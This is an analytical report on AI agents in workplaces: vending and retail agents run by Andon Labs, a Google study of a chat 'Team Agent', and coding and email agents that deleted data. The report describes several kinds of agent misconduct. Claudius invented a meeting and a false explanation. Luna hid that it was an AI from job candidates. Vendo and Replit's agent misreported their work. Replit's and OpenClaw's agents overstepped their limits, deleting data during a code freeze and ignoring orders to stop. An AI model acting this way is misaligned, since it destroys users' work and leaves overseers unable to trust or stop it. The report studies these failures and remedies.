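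The Andon Labs employee whom Claudius accused of unprofessional conduct had much less reason to laugh. In this case the managers had built the agent and knew to doubt it. A manager at an ordinary company may have no quick way to tell whether the agent or the employee is making things up, and the complaint might stay on file. If the emails had reached security staff, they would have had to consider whether someone had broken into the system. Anthropic acknowledges that such behavior could distress an agent's customers and coworkers, but it does not say how the accused employee felt.

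Trying to trick the agent was sensible as well as entertaining. Someone who talks it into giving her a free cube learns how far to trust its prices, and because she does it on Slack, the operator can learn too. But such testing depends on novelty. After many months, Anthropic noticed that its staff were doing less of it and that an AI-run shop in the office had become "surprisingly normal." It then looked for new testers elsewhere. An operator who relies on amused colleagues to find faults will probably hear about fewer of them as the novelty fades, even if the agent hasn't improved.

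### An explanation that ended the episode

The April Fool story was an external attribution, because it blamed whoever had supposedly modified Claudius. It was also false, so anyone who believed it would have looked for a prankster instead of a fault in the model or its setup. It included no apology to the employee Claudius had accused and no reason to think the confusion wouldn't return. The notes Claudius used as its memory also still contained a record of the invented meeting, unless someone had deleted it.

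Claudius may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. A language model continues the text in front of it, and by that morning that text included many claims to be human. The story about a meeting with security let Claudius go back to calling itself an AI without contradicting those claims. Anthropic similarly thinks that the date "seemed to provide it with a pathway out." To colleagues, an agent that has talked itself back to normal looks much like one that somebody has repaired. In this case, they could have checked by asking security staff whether the meeting had happened.

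A later agent handled a smaller fabrication better. Luna, which runs a store in San Francisco for Andon Labs, told an NBC interviewer why the store stocked a particular brand of tea, although the store doesn't sell tea. Moneywise reports that Luna sent an email within minutes of the interview: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." This correction is specific and easy to check, and it doesn't invent a cause. Luna also wrote in the email that it tends to fabricate details "under conversational pressure," which is much harder to check. The confessions of agents that deleted data, described below, have the same problem.

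### What improved the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

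One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

The companies also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other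 branded goods, was more useful because its job was clearly separate.

These figures don't show how much each change contributed, because the companies kept adjusting the setup and the staff who shopped there had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

None of the listed changes specifically addressed the confusion of April 1. Anthropic describes no second episode of that kind, but other strange behavior appeared. Claudius and Cash sometimes messaged each other all night, until their business talk turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence." One of Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that this was "a bit annoying to wake up" to. Firmer instructions eventually stopped it.

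Staff also continued to find weaknesses:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. It then tried to hire the person who had reported them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.
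- During a vote on a name for the new boss, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organization supported one suggestion, and Claudius believed him. It ended up announcing that a human employee named Mihir was the actual CEO.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive. He said the shop was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring," and he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a business interest in saying so, and in December 2025 Anthropic still thought the agents needed a great deal of human support. But newer models had come out since then, and his co-founder Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become better at not setting prices too low.

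### Newsrooms, a store and a café

In late 2025, Anthropic lent a machine to new testers, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*. The technology columnist Joanna Stern led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). One of her colleagues made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. According to FlowingData, Claudius dropped all its prices to zero. Ben's Bites' *In an experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the WSJ newsroom* puts the losses at more than $1,000 and mentions a free PlayStation and a live fish. The newsroom tried both the original setup and the improved one, so these stories alone don't show how much the improvements helped against people determined to cheat.

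About 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, a trick that had worked before. But with dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. The false records would matter more to a colleague than the forged letter, because a colleague might not think to check an order marked as complete.

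Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of people who depend on them for their daily work. One agent, Luna, runs a store with two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it thought this would make them harder to hire. Claudius's claim to be wearing a blazer was too absurd for anyone at Anthropic to believe, but a candidate on the phone could easily take Luna for a person, and might later see the omission as a failure of integrity. Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's (2026) *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. The dismissal may have been fair, but staff can't easily follow rules that their manager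 forgets.

An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. It ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas display its odd purchases to customers on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame." The shelf is a joke, but unlike the April Fool story, it also keeps a public record of the agent's mistakes.

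*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on some days Mona ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days.

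## An AI agent placed in the chats of more than 20 work teams

Vendors now sell AI agents that join a team's group chat as an extra colleague. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes how people reacted to one, called Team Agent. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months, and it gave more than 11,000 responses. Some people found it distracting, although it averaged only about five responses per team per working day if every team had it for the whole period.

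Team Agent had its own account, like a human colleague, and worked in chats, shared documents, code repositories and bug trackers (where engineers record software faults). It could act without being asked. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings and wrote documents based on what it had read in the chat, and coached people on how they spoke to each other. It was instructed to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

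### Consent and the authors' stake

Every team member signed a consent form before Team Agent joined. An administrator in each team chose which folders and documents the agent could open by default. Teams could restrict its unprompted private messages to people who had agreed to receive them, and anyone could hide a message, document or bug from it by adding the tag "#NoAgent". What people told it in private stayed out of the group chat. A team could also remove it from the chat.

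Team Agent's developers wrote the paper with other employees of the same organization. All list Google as their employer, though the paper doesn't name the company where the teams worked. The researchers who ran the interviews joined after the agent was in use. They alone chose the participants, analyzed the answers and decided how to present them. The developers saw only the conclusions and anonymized quotations, then reviewed the finished paper and helped describe the technology. This is a reasonable safeguard, and the paper doesn't read as promotional. But participants were criticizing their employer's software to fellow employees, so some may have held back.

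The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers. Eight had used the agent for a month or less, including four who had used it for a week.

Interviews like these can show that a reaction occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is. Counting how many interviewees reported a reaction would be especially misleading here, because the researchers deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't. They also didn't measure trust, stress or chat activity before and after the agent was added, so a remark that a team now chats less is only an impression. These employees were used to trying out new AI, which may have made them more patient than most people.

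### Sixteen bugs for a vice president

Team Agent often misunderstood what its colleagues' documents and messages were for. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs, although an executive would not be the one fixing them. It treated old notes as current policy. When people were casually swapping ideas, it turned the conversation into documents that nobody opened.

One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues that it was looking good. Team Agent then posted a link to it. The agent had permission to open the file, but the participant hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet.

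The agent also compared different versions of documents and reported the differences as contradictions. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to many notifications about comments the agent had left overnight. Participant P1 said this "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning."

Few of these acts were errors in the ordinary sense. The link to the poster worked and the documents did differ, so a test of whether the agent could find files or compare texts would have missed the problem.

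An unnecessary message also wastes more time in a group than in a private conversation. If each reader takes ten seconds to see that a message doesn't concern them, it wastes a minute and a half in a team of nine. In one participant's company channel, which had 1,500 people, it could waste more than four hours. An agent that is right often enough to be a good personal assistant may therefore be too unreliable to speak up in a large channel.

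Some of the strangest behavior was social. Team Agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately criticized the language and mood of the person who made it, which alarmed P7. (The paper says in one place that P7 received the criticism and in another that someone on P7's team did.) On another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking." The agent replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer the lead to "take this offline instead of saying in public to me."

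The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot. P8, who told the story, thought the reply encouraged good behavior and concluded, "It has a feeling." But when people complain privately, as the agent requested, the rest of the team doesn't learn from the complaint that the agent is misbehaving. People who accept that criticizing an agent in public is rude may also report fewer of its faults.

### What people liked

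Other people said Team Agent had helped them. P5 had posted a design document that needed approval, but it got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent found P5's, and the lead approved it. P5 also appreciated a private message from the agent pointing out that some work had drifted from the team's plan.

The agent managed conversations well when this required little social understanding. It suggested a meeting after one long exchange, and it asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. P8 thought it had handled this very nicely. But in another chat, it proposed a meeting to people who were happily discussing different points of view. P13 noted that such a proposal is awkward because someone has to turn down a colleague for a meeting that neither of them wanted.

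Several participants wanted the agent to be more assertive. P10 said that a good program manager challenges people and that the agent should too. P1, who manages people, could imagine benefiting from an agent that objected to a manager's bad behavior in the chat when nobody else dared to. But P2 and P6 didn't want any feedback from an agent on their own development.

Some people both praised and criticized Team Agent. P1 called it a "lifesaver" but also described the morning of false alarms. P7 praised it for finding a fault in a way that probably no human would have tried, but complained that it cluttered documents with mistaken diagnoses. Qadri and colleagues attribute both its best and worst results to its freedom to act unprompted. Making it wait for instructions would probably prevent many false alarms, but would also prevent some of its discoveries.

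### Talking in front of the agent

Several participants felt that Team Agent was watching them. P7 compared it to "big brother." P2 felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent. P13 had tried to keep the team's chat candid and thought the agent's presence undermined this.

Some people moved their conversations elsewhere. P10 described discussing hiring outside the agent's view, and P13 used a private chat to keep some autonomy. P7 suspected that the team was using its main chat less. A separate chat was simpler than the "#NoAgent" tag, which could have hidden individual messages. People would have had to remember to add the tag each time, and it might have drawn attention to what they were hiding.

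According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent collected data in the same way as the company's email and chat systems. But those systems stored people's words without commenting on them, while Team Agent had a friendly persona and offered opinions about tone. People could forget that the chat system kept records, but a message from Team Agent criticizing a joke reminded them that it was reading what they wrote.

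The risk of leaks was also real, as the unfinished poster showed. Some teams used one copy of the agent, with one memory, in several chats. P8 worried that the agent might reveal to a group of 1,500 people something it had learned in a group of 20. Keeping private conversations out of the group chat reduced this risk but made the agent less useful. P9 pointed out that a human program manager can use what someone tells them in private to guide a group without revealing it. The agent couldn't do this because the developers had blocked it from using anything from private conversations in the group chat.

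None of this shows that Team Agent harmed anyone's health, and its private criticism was much milder than the public attack described in a later case. But forced cheerfulness and secret side chats can damage a team even if nobody is seriously distressed. Colleagues outside the side chat miss the discussion, and the operator may not hear what people really think of the agent.

### Ignoring it, watching it or limiting it

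Participants reduced their reliance on Team Agent in different ways. P2 learned early "not to trust it" and began ignoring it. P3 felt obliged to "watch its every action." P16's team treated it as a new hire and gave it minor tasks inside the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. P15's team also kept it to contained, low-risk work.

Of these responses, limiting the agent's tasks comes closest to calibrated trust. P2 avoided the false alarms but would also have missed any useful warnings. P3 could catch mistakes, but only by spending time that the agent was supposed to save. By limiting the agent to minor tasks, P16's team could learn what it did well without risking much, provided they didn't assume that success at those tasks meant it was ready for any task.

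Constant checking is tiring as well as slow, but Qadri and colleagues didn't measure how much strain it caused. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) summarizes a seven-month study that did measure strain, among nurses on a nuclear medicine ward who worked with a delivery robot and a communication app. The robot and app had no direct effect on the nurses' stress or on how far they walked, though the number of walks they made was associated with stress and a sense of interruption. A new machine may therefore neither relieve nor exhaust the people who work with it. But a robot that carries supplies is simpler than an agent that edits documents and messages colleagues, and it requires a different kind of attention.

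Being responsible for an AI system's decisions without controlling them may also cause strain. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who used AI systems at work, including bank employees who had to tell customers about automated loan decisions. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." These workers often couldn't see why the system had refused a loan or add information it had missed. Someone who answers for an AI agent's work may be in a similar position if she can't trace what it did. The interviews suggest that she would probably be frustrated, but they didn't measure how much.

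### When everyone thinks someone is helping

P4 noticed that people sometimes stopped answering requests for help once Team Agent had reacted to them, even though the agent wasn't actually helping. P4 said, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it." P4 called this a bystander effect, the psychologists' term for people's tendency to hold back from helping when others who might help are present.

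P2's complaint about emojis suggests how this could happen. In workplace chats, a thumbs-up or eyes emoji often means that somebody has seen a request or dealt with it. Team Agent also reacted with emojis, so colleagues had to work out whether its reactions meant anything. If a person reacts and then does nothing, colleagues can embarrass them into helping, but nobody is accountable in this way when an agent does the same.

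This is one participant's account, and nobody compared response times with and without the agent. The opposite happened with P5's lost design document, when the agent brought a neglected request back to human attention by passing the document to someone who could approve it. An agent could likewise draw people's attention to requests for help by naming a suitable colleague or making clear that it hasn't taken on the problem. Qadri and colleagues didn't test either remedy.

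AI can also affect whether people ask for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 US office workers imagined preparing a presentation due that day. They each read ten scenarios, most of which had them using AI for a task such as brainstorming or proofreading. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

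Using AI lowered these ratings by an average of 0.24 points. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41, and was 0.26 for proofreading. It was smaller, and not statistically significant, when people were looking for information or wanted reassurance about their own view. One participant still valued colleagues' help but expected to need less of it. The scenarios didn't vary whether the AI made mistakes, so the result doesn't show how erratic behavior affects the ratings.

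People were also 0.31 points less inclined to seek help after using AI privately than after using it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it being used. Since the scenarios were divided about equally between the two, these figures imply that private use made people about 0.39 points less inclined to seek help than working without AI, while shared use made them only about 0.09 points less inclined. Participants explained that in a shared workspace, colleagues could already see the background and the effort the person asking had made.

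This may be compatible with P4's experience, even though Team Agent also worked in full view, because Chow and colleagues studied people deciding whether to ask a colleague for help, while P4 described colleagues deciding whether to answer. A visible AI could make someone more comfortable asking for help, because everyone can see what she has tried, but also make her colleagues less likely to answer, because they can see that the agent has replied.

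The experiment recorded only what people said they would do. It also excluded people who distrusted AI and those who used it at work less than a few times a week. The results are therefore better evidence about colleagues who use AI willingly than about people like P2, who had stopped relying on the agent.

If people do ask each other for less help, they may lose personal connection as well as information. Lee and colleagues interviewed a worker at a chain where an AI system organized shifts. The worker missed "the connections I had with managers or even other workers." Chow and colleagues cite research that links frequent AI use at work with loneliness, insomnia and heavier drinking. The same research found that AI use increased people's need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more. The links with loneliness, insomnia and drinking don't show that AI caused them, and the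 harms of frequent AI use aren't necessarily those of supervising an agent.

### Why some teams forgave it

Participants who felt they had chosen Team Agent were more patient with its mistakes. P14's team had given it a name and female pronouns, and P14 accepted its shortcomings because "it's all learning curve." P15, whose team had long been experimenting with AI to improve its report writing, compared the agent to a puppy, cute and full of potential but "not something that you trust yet." This comparison shows that people can forgive an agent without relying on it, which is often sensible.

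P13, by contrast, felt that Team Agent had been "thrust upon us" and described it as "the person who speaks the most who is least invited." P2 couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from the agent. Both worked under the same consent rules as the others. Signing may not feel like much of a choice when the rest of the team is adopting the agent. A list of people who accept private messages protects them only if the administrator explains it and sets it up properly.

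Qadri and colleagues conclude that people tolerate more failures when they feel in control of how an agent arrives and what its limits are. This is plausible, but the supporting quotations come from only five people. The cause could also run the other way, since annoyed users may remember the agent's arrival as an imposition and satisfied users may remember it as a joint experiment. A company could test this by letting randomly chosen teams decide whether to adopt an agent and assigning one to the rest.

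The teams' work may also explain some of the difference. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital and found that units with different patients reacted to it very differently. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine and social life. Staff on the medical units resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot made more work for them than it saved, and it often got stuck in their busy, cluttered corridors.

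*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study, quotes staff from both wards. One person on the post-natal ward called the robot "my buddy." The robot made the same announcements on the oncology ward, where staff could not spare the attention as easily. A member of the nursing staff there shouted at it for announcing its arrival during a phone call and threatened to "kick you in your camera," and some of the staff did kick it.

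In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot (2010) adds that the robot needed somebody to load it. In the post-natal unit a staff member was always available, while in oncology people often had to stop what they were doing to take a patient to surgery. Team Agent's users may have differed in the same way. A false alarm is much more annoying an hour before a deadline than on a quiet afternoon, but Qadri and colleagues don't report how busy each team was.

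Who benefits also matters. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied robots that moved heavy carts through the basement of a Danish hospital. The hospital had bought them to spare its kitchen staff. The porters who shared the corridors got no benefit from the robots but had to slow down behind them. Some porters switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

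When a robot was late, the kitchen staff couldn't tell whether it had broken down or a porter had stopped it. Eight of the 16 people interviewed did the robots' tasks themselves because they couldn't rely on the robots. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that the people the robots were supposed to help had ended up taking care of the robots. An apology from the robot would have been useless, because it wouldn't have sped up the porters' work or helped the kitchen staff know when a cart would arrive.

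The comparison suggests consulting both the team that wants an agent and everyone it will interrupt before it starts work. The vice president tagged in 16 bugs, much like the porters, bore some of the burden of a tool meant to help other people. The vendor can also use such complaints. Aethon, which made the robot in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study, was using the findings to improve the robot's design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

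Nurses still find some newer delivery robots irritating. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that a health system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced 14 robots called Moxi in 2023 and had suspended the program by 2025. Nurses called them annoying, but administrators also said that the robots didn't make financial sense, so staff resistance may not have been the deciding factor. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, five other hospitals confirmed that they were still using Moxi, and the remaining nine that were contacted didn't respond.

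### Earning the right to act

Team Agent acted on its own from the first day, and P13 objected mainly to how early this was: "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." P11 compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call "earned" agency. A team would first give an agent narrow instructions and let it act unprompted only after it had proved dependable.

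People who haven't used such agents have asked for something similar. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 23 managers and workers imagined AI agents that stood in for a manager, copying the manager's style and attending meetings. They wanted trust in these agents to develop gradually, within clear limits on what the agents could do. The study shows that this idea appeals to people, but didn't test whether it works.

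Comparing an agent to a junior employee can mislead colleagues into judging one ability from another. That is reasonable with a person, because someone who is good at difficult work can usually manage basic courtesy too. But P3 pointed out that an agent may be excellent at finding faults in code and still get "all the social norms wrong." An agent's record on one task should therefore count only for that task. Under the formula in the worked example above, an agent that had filed 38 bugs without a mistake but had never commented privately on anyone's tone would still have an estimated failure rate of 50 percent for such comments.

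Earned agency also depends on an operator being able to take back the agent's freedom, for instance by returning it to simple tasks when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Someone needs the authority to do this, and with Team Agent it wasn't always clear who had it. P14 compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing."

The team also has to be able to see what the agent has learned. When P14 told Team Agent to respond less often, it answered "Sure," but P14 couldn't tell whether it had stored the instruction, or where. P14 could only find out by waiting to see whether the agent interrupted again. A list of the agent's standing instructions that anyone on the team could read and edit would have been more useful than a warmer reply.

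Undoing Team Agent's actions was also difficult. Chat and document software is designed for people, who can explain what they did, take the blame and reverse their mistakes. When Team Agent made a series of edits across a shared document, the people working with it couldn't easily tell those edits from everyone else's, review them or reverse them. Qadri and colleagues call for separate permissions for agents, visible labels on the actions agents start and a simple way to undo those actions.

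These tools would help a team recover without having to trust the agent's account of what it had done. They would also make it safer to give the agent more freedom, since a mistake does less harm if it takes one click to reverse instead of a morning. But some mistakes can't be reversed. Deleting a link to an unfinished poster doesn't make people forget what they saw, so the agent should ask the poster's author before sharing the file.

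## AI agents that deleted data and then apologized

In July 2025, an AI agent building an app for the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin deleted the app's live database and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. He tried anyway and got it back. In February 2026, another agent began clearing the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's AI lab. It continued when she ordered it to stop, so she shut it down. Both agents confessed and apologized.

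### Nine days with Replit's agent

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts. On July 12 he wrote happily about a prototype he had built in a few hours. On July 17 he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used", although he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days on his latest project.

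By July 18 he was complaining that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day." It had covered up faults with invented data and reports, and had misreported the result of a test. Then he found that the live database was gone. The agent had deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings written in capital letters.

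When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run a database command without permission and said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. On July 19 he found that the rollback did work, and he went back to using Replit. On July 20 he tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke that freeze too.

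Accounts of the damage vary. The agent said it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days, and heise online puts his loss at around 100 hours. The database held real records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, but the app was a demonstration, and The Stack thought the word "production" somewhat overstated what it called a pet project. The rollback restored the records, so even 100 hours may overstate the lasting loss.

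The two accounts also differ on the order of events. SFist (2025) describes the agent inventing reports and user data to cover up the deletion, while The Register places the invented data before the deletion. If The Register is right, Lemkin believed the agent when it told him his data were beyond recovery, even though he had already caught it making things up.

### An inbox too large for the test

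Yue was using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through a user's accounts and computer. She had come to trust it with small tasks after it worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to."

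The agent started deleting. In Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old." Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb," and ended its processes there.

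TechBriefly reports that the Meta AI director lost more than 200 emails, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds", and Gizmodo reports that she lost her entire inbox. HackerNoon writes that the agent "bulk-trashed" the emails, which would be much less serious than permanently deleting them, since email services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

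Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows this limit, the agent's software compacts it by replacing the older part with a shorter summary, and the model continues from there. If the summary kept the task of clearing out old mail but dropped the condition to ask first, the agent would have gone ahead without her approval.

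This also explains why the test inbox misled her. Suppose the model can take in 150,000 words and an average email has 150. Compaction then starts after about 1,000 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails uses only 7,500 words, so repeating the test would not have shown Yue what happens when the session gets too long. The worked example above assumed that past jobs were like the next one, but here they differed in length, which determines whether compaction starts. A better test would have given the agent permission to read the full inbox but not to delete anything.

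The explanation is Yue's own, though she wasn't certain of it, and according to CoClaw the public evidence doesn't independently confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were among the newest messages in the session. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands, but this is a guess. CoClaw treats asking for approval and being able to stop the agent as separate problems, which seems right. An order in the chat works only if the model reads and obeys it. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's response.

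### What "I panicked" explains

Replit's agent expressed a lot of remorse. It called the deletion a "catastrophic error in judgment" and, when Lemkin asked, rated its severity 95 out of 100. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent had already written an apology email at Lemkin's request before he discovered the deletion, and that he found lies or half-truths in that email too.

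A person who says "I panicked" is describing, however imperfectly, something they went through, whereas a language model asked for its reasons writes a new piece of text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, argues that a model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers. An explanation can therefore be coherent and wrong. One reason the paper gives is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, his question already contained most of what the agent went on to confess.

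*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to compare its explanations with. They have to infer from its behavior whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually affected the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates one way to do this. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and explains that this seems generous. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model's judgment changes, they can attribute the change to that word because nothing else differs, and a faithful explanation should then mention it.

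Replit could have tested part of the agent's confession in the same way. Engineers would restore the session to the moment before the deletion and rerun it many times, since a model can behave differently each time. The database would appear empty in some runs and show its records in others. If the agent ran the destructive command equally often in both cases, the apparently empty database wasn't the cause. But no rerun would show that the agent had panicked, and calling it panic doesn't help anyone prevent the next deletion.

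*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior help other models predict what it will do. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. An agent's account of a failure is therefore a reasonable place to start an investigation, especially if it names a command that engineers can look up in the logs.

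The most harmful statement in the confession by Lemkin's Replit agent was about the database, not the agent's motives. People tend to believe an admission of serious damage because a person has little reason to exaggerate their own guilt. A language model has no job or reputation to protect, so its admissions don't deserve this extra trust. The agent overstated the damage at least once, when it ruled out recovery, and probably again when it wrote that it had destroyed months of work.

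### A promise in a file

Yue's agent admitted that it had violated her instructions and apologized, according to Particle's *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. It also promised not to do it again and wrote the promise into a file called MEMORY.md. According to 3DTested, the file's contents effectively survive compaction.

The promise would have meant very little without the file. Unlike a person, an agent may have no memory of a promise in its next session, or even later in the same session if compaction removes it. Yue's agent apologized, but it also made a small technical change by saving the rule in a file that she could open and check.

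But an agent can break a rule it has been given. Lemkin's project already had a file, replit.md, with instructions to change nothing without explicit permission and to show him every proposed change first. The agent cited this rule when it confessed to breaking it. According to Gizmodo, it had also apologized a day or so before the deletion for doing something he had explicitly told it not to do. In one of the robot experiments described earlier, making a promise and breaking it did more harm than saying nothing.

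The same thing happened to PocketOS in April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Crane as saying that the company had used "the best model the industry sells" and given it explicit safety rules.

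Removing the agent's ability to break the rule is safer. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, she would have received a list of suggestions no matter what the agent forgot. For jobs that require changes, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to a fixed script. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), he says the script can record its changes and create a file for undoing them.

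### What Replit repaired

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered Lemkin publicly on July 20, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible." According to Gizmodo, he also apologized, offered a refund and promised to investigate what had gone wrong. Unlike the anonymous operator in the next case, he made commitments under his own name that customers could check. SaaStr reports that within 72 hours he had announced changes that addressed most of the faults.

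| What went wrong | Replit's remedy | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent worked on the live database | Separate test and live databases, with the agent restricted to the test one by default | The change began as a beta version and took weeks to reach everyone |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | The agent must consult Replit's documentation, and restoring takes one click | The agent could still misread the documentation |
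| The agent ignored the code freeze | A mode for planning without changing code | SaaStr thought users still couldn't enforce a true freeze |
| Lemkin lost time and money | Apology and refund | A refund doesn't return the hours |

Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects the live data even if the agent misunderstands an order, ignores it or invents a reason afterwards. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, since nobody there had realized that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. But the fix protects only Replit's customers. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. It too accepted the blame, and backups saved only part of the data.

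The second remedy filled a gap in the agent's knowledge. Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reversed database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to the company's documentation on backups. Patrick Purvis, a Replit spokesman, told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said that Lemkin couldn't restore his data, and that the company had fixed the problem by making it search the documentation. SaaStr calls the episode "stressful," and some of that stress must have come from the false answer. A correct answer would have spared Lemkin more of it than any apology.

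A restore function can also justify relying on an agent that is no more reliable than before. In the worked example above, checking was worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeded 3 percent. If the colleague can undo the $500 of damage for $50, that threshold rises to 30 percent. Her estimate after the failure was about 5 percent, so she could have skipped the 26 extra checks. This assumes that she notices failures in time to undo them.

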